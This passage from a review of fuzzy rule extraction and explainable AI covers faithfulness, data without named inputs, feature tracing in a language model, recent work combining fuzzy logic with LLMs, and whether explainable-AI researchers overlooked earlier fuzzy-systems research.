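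The methods differ more in what they are meant to explain. Of the 81 rule extraction methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues counted, 78 describe the network as a whole and only three explain single decisions. LIME and SHAP start from single decisions. Someone whose loan application was refused will mostly care about that one decision. Yet explaining one case at a time is older than either approach. MYCIN did it when a physician typed WHY, and Mitra's fuzzy system for liver diseases also did it.

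Researchers now also pay more attention to whether an explanation reflects the actual calculation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats this question separately and calls the property faithfulness. It concludes that fuzzy rule bases are undoubtedly faithful, provided that the inputs are normalised first. This makes sense because the rules are the model. The framework also calls fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules self-explanatory, but not every trained rule base is. For example, the fan rules that ended up with speeds of −50 and 150 are faithful, but nobody would understand them from their words.

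Researchers still don't agree on what to call the goal. Pickering, Cohen and De Baets (2025) examined fuzzy models from the point of view of explainable AI in *A narrative review on the interpretability of fuzzy rule-based models*. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* quotes their definitions, under which a model is explainable if it can make itself understandable to a person through explanation, and interpretable if a person can tell its meaning in the light of their own beliefs, judgement or circumstances. On these definitions, MYCIN was explainable because it answered questions about its advice, while a printed list of fuzzy rules is at most interpretable, and only for some readers. Fernandez and colleagues use the two words interchangeably and note that there is little consensus about either.

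The translations of the 1990s produced a rule base, which the reader had to interpret. Anyone who has to answer an applicant under Article 86 also needs a program or a colleague to interpret the rules.

### Inputs without names

The old methods still apply with little change where the inputs are named measurements. Tekin's tests in 2026 used tables of customers, houses and defendants, and the ship model has 15 inputs that any inspector can name. Medicine has many such tables, but it also has images and continuous signals such as heart recordings. Cao, Zhou and colleagues compared fuzzy rules with other explanation methods on all three kinds of data in *Fuzzy inference system with interpretable fuzzy rules* (2024). They wrote that researchers had paid too little attention to how the kind of data affects the use of fuzzy rules.

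A network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. With three linguistic terms for each pixel, a rule base covering every combination would have 3⁷⁸⁴ rules, a number with 375 digits. The exact translation with the interactive-or would need only 100 rules for a network with 100 hidden units and one output. However, each rule would have 784 clauses about the brightness of single pixels, or 78,400 clauses in all. The rules would be correct, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them about what the network recognises, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

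Rules are even harder to write for models that process text. A condition on the third word of a sentence has no fixed meaning, since adding one word at the beginning shifts all the others. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. Any useful condition has to refer to something the model computes in these layers, such as whether the text is about a city in Texas.

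Thrun had already pointed out that single hidden units often don't stand for anything nameable, so examining them one by one, as decompositional extraction does, may not reveal such conditions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that the right terms for the rules may be patterns across groups of units. Someone has to find and name these patterns before they can be used in rules.

Researchers have made some progress with this. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. Their method has roughly three steps:

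1. They train a second network to rewrite the activity inside the model as a combination of features from a list of millions. Only a few features are active at a time.
2. They look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For one particular prompt, they trace which features strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the answer.

One prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found features for Texas and for the idea of a capital, which together led to "Austin". When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the model's answers, because changing the features labelled "Texas" changed the answer as the label predicts.

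The finding resembles the rule "if the state is Texas and the question asks for a capital, then the answer is Austin". Features can be active to different degrees, so a fuzzy rule might describe them quite well. But almost all the work is in finding and labelling the features, and the methods of the 1990s have no step for that. The researchers also reported that their approach gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each label is a judgement based on a sample of texts, so it may not accurately describe what the feature responds to, just as the name of a trained fuzzy set may not accurately describe the set.

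DCNFIS attaches fuzzy rules to unnamed features, so the rules' conditions are unnamed too. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues avoided this problem by describing CLIP's embeddings through the tone of the texts, but such rules leave out whatever CLIP has learned that is unrelated to tone.

Most current work that combines fuzzy logic with language models has a different purpose. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (2026) reviews 70 studies published between November 2022 and June 2026, 54 of which are about reasoning under uncertainty. Rule-based systems are the most common design, with 40 studies. Only three studies put fuzzy logic into attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Across the literature, the review found accuracy gains of 1.5% to 3.0% and a substantial reduction in hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

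The review lists lack of interpretability among the weaknesses of language models that fuzzy logic might help with. Its five research questions cover frameworks for combining fuzzy logic with language models, better reasoning, fewer hallucinations, fuzzy measures for evaluation, and practical obstacles, but none is about turning what a trained language model has learned into fuzzy rules. One of the obstacles it lists is the explosion in the number of rules, which also limited ANFIS in 1993.

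### Was the earlier work overlooked?

Fuzzy researchers sometimes complain that explainable AI rediscovered their subject without noticing them. They were present from the start. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar reported in *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research Field* (2018) that about a third of the contributions to explainable AI came from the fuzzy logic community. That doesn't show that anyone else read their work, so other researchers' citations are better evidence of whether it was noticed.

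Several general surveys cite fuzzy work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) has a passage on fuzzy rule-based systems, which it considers more understandable because they work in linguistic terms. It adds that people sometimes move from ordinary to fuzzy rules because a fuzzy rule can cover a greater range, so fewer or shorter rules are needed. The reference list of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) includes papers on the balance between accuracy and interpretability in fuzzy systems, and on readable fuzzy models for diagnosing cancer. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) states that interpretability has long been central to fuzzy logic. It also repeats a criticism from within the field that fuzzy researchers have tended to take interpretability for granted, although fuzzy models aren't automatically interpretable.

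The claim of complete neglect is therefore false, but a narrower complaint is easier to defend. These passages treat fuzzy rule bases as one kind of readable model that a designer might choose instead of a network. Much of the work of the 1990s aimed instead to explain an existing network, and this part is easier to miss. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from networks but covered only crisp rules. They knew of fuzzy extraction, since they listed fuzzy rules among the rule types, but left it to future work.

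Even authors who favour fuzzy rules can overlook the method's history. The abstract of *Fuzzy inference system with interpretable fuzzy rules* describes fuzzy rules as having "emerged as a novel and powerful tool" for communication between people and AI. The paper appeared almost fifty years after Mamdani and Assilian used fuzzy rules to control a steam engine.

Work on crisp rule extraction has also continued. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe a series of methods starting with CRED, which approximates each unit of a network by a decision tree. DeepRED extended this to networks with several hidden layers, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, a problem that a later method removed. LORE, from 2018, explains a single decision by generating similar cases with a genetic algorithm and fitting a decision tree to the model's outputs for them. It reports both a rule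 and the changes that would have reversed the decision. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did something similar with a fuzzy tree for the ship's engine. Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues review suit networks with no more than three hidden layers. For deep networks, they recommend pedagogical methods but warn that these only approximate the network.

Rule extraction may have declined after the 1990s because interest in neural networks did. If so, the newer researchers took up a subject on which work had largely stopped, and most of its methods weren't designed for the networks and data they faced. Unfamiliarity with the earlier literature may therefore not be the main reason they started again with different tools.

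Fuzzy researchers made their case to the new field around the time these surveys appeared. Hani Hagras argued in *Toward Human-Understandable, Explainable AI* (2018) that fuzzy systems deserved more attention as a way to let lay users understand and analyse an AI system. Fernandez and colleagues argued for fuzzy rule bases with rules and fuzzy sets produced by evolutionary algorithms, which include genetic algorithms. These algorithms can optimise accuracy and readability together and give the designer several compromises between them. The group recommended this approach for medicine, finance and detecting computer intrusions, where people have to trust each decision.

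Their paper states twice that fuzzy rule bases are not interpretable in themselves, and it accepts that a fuzzy system designed mainly for accuracy can hardly compete with deep learning. They therefore regard the two as complementary and suggest combining them, for instance by putting fuzzy rules in the last layer of a deep network, as DCNFIS later did. They don't show that readers understand the resulting rules better than they would understand a small decision tree. Hüllermeier's criticism makes such evidence all the more necessary. Without it, someone outside the field who knew all this work could still choose a decision tree.

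Researchers working on fuzzy rules have also paid little attention to explainable AI. Gökmen and colleagues took the structure of their fuzzy additive model from the newer field's neural additive models, which give each input its own small network so that a user can inspect each input's effect separately. But such borrowing came late. In December 2025, eight years after SHAP appeared, *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* stated that nobody had yet reported calculating the importance of the inputs to a fuzzy rule-based model.
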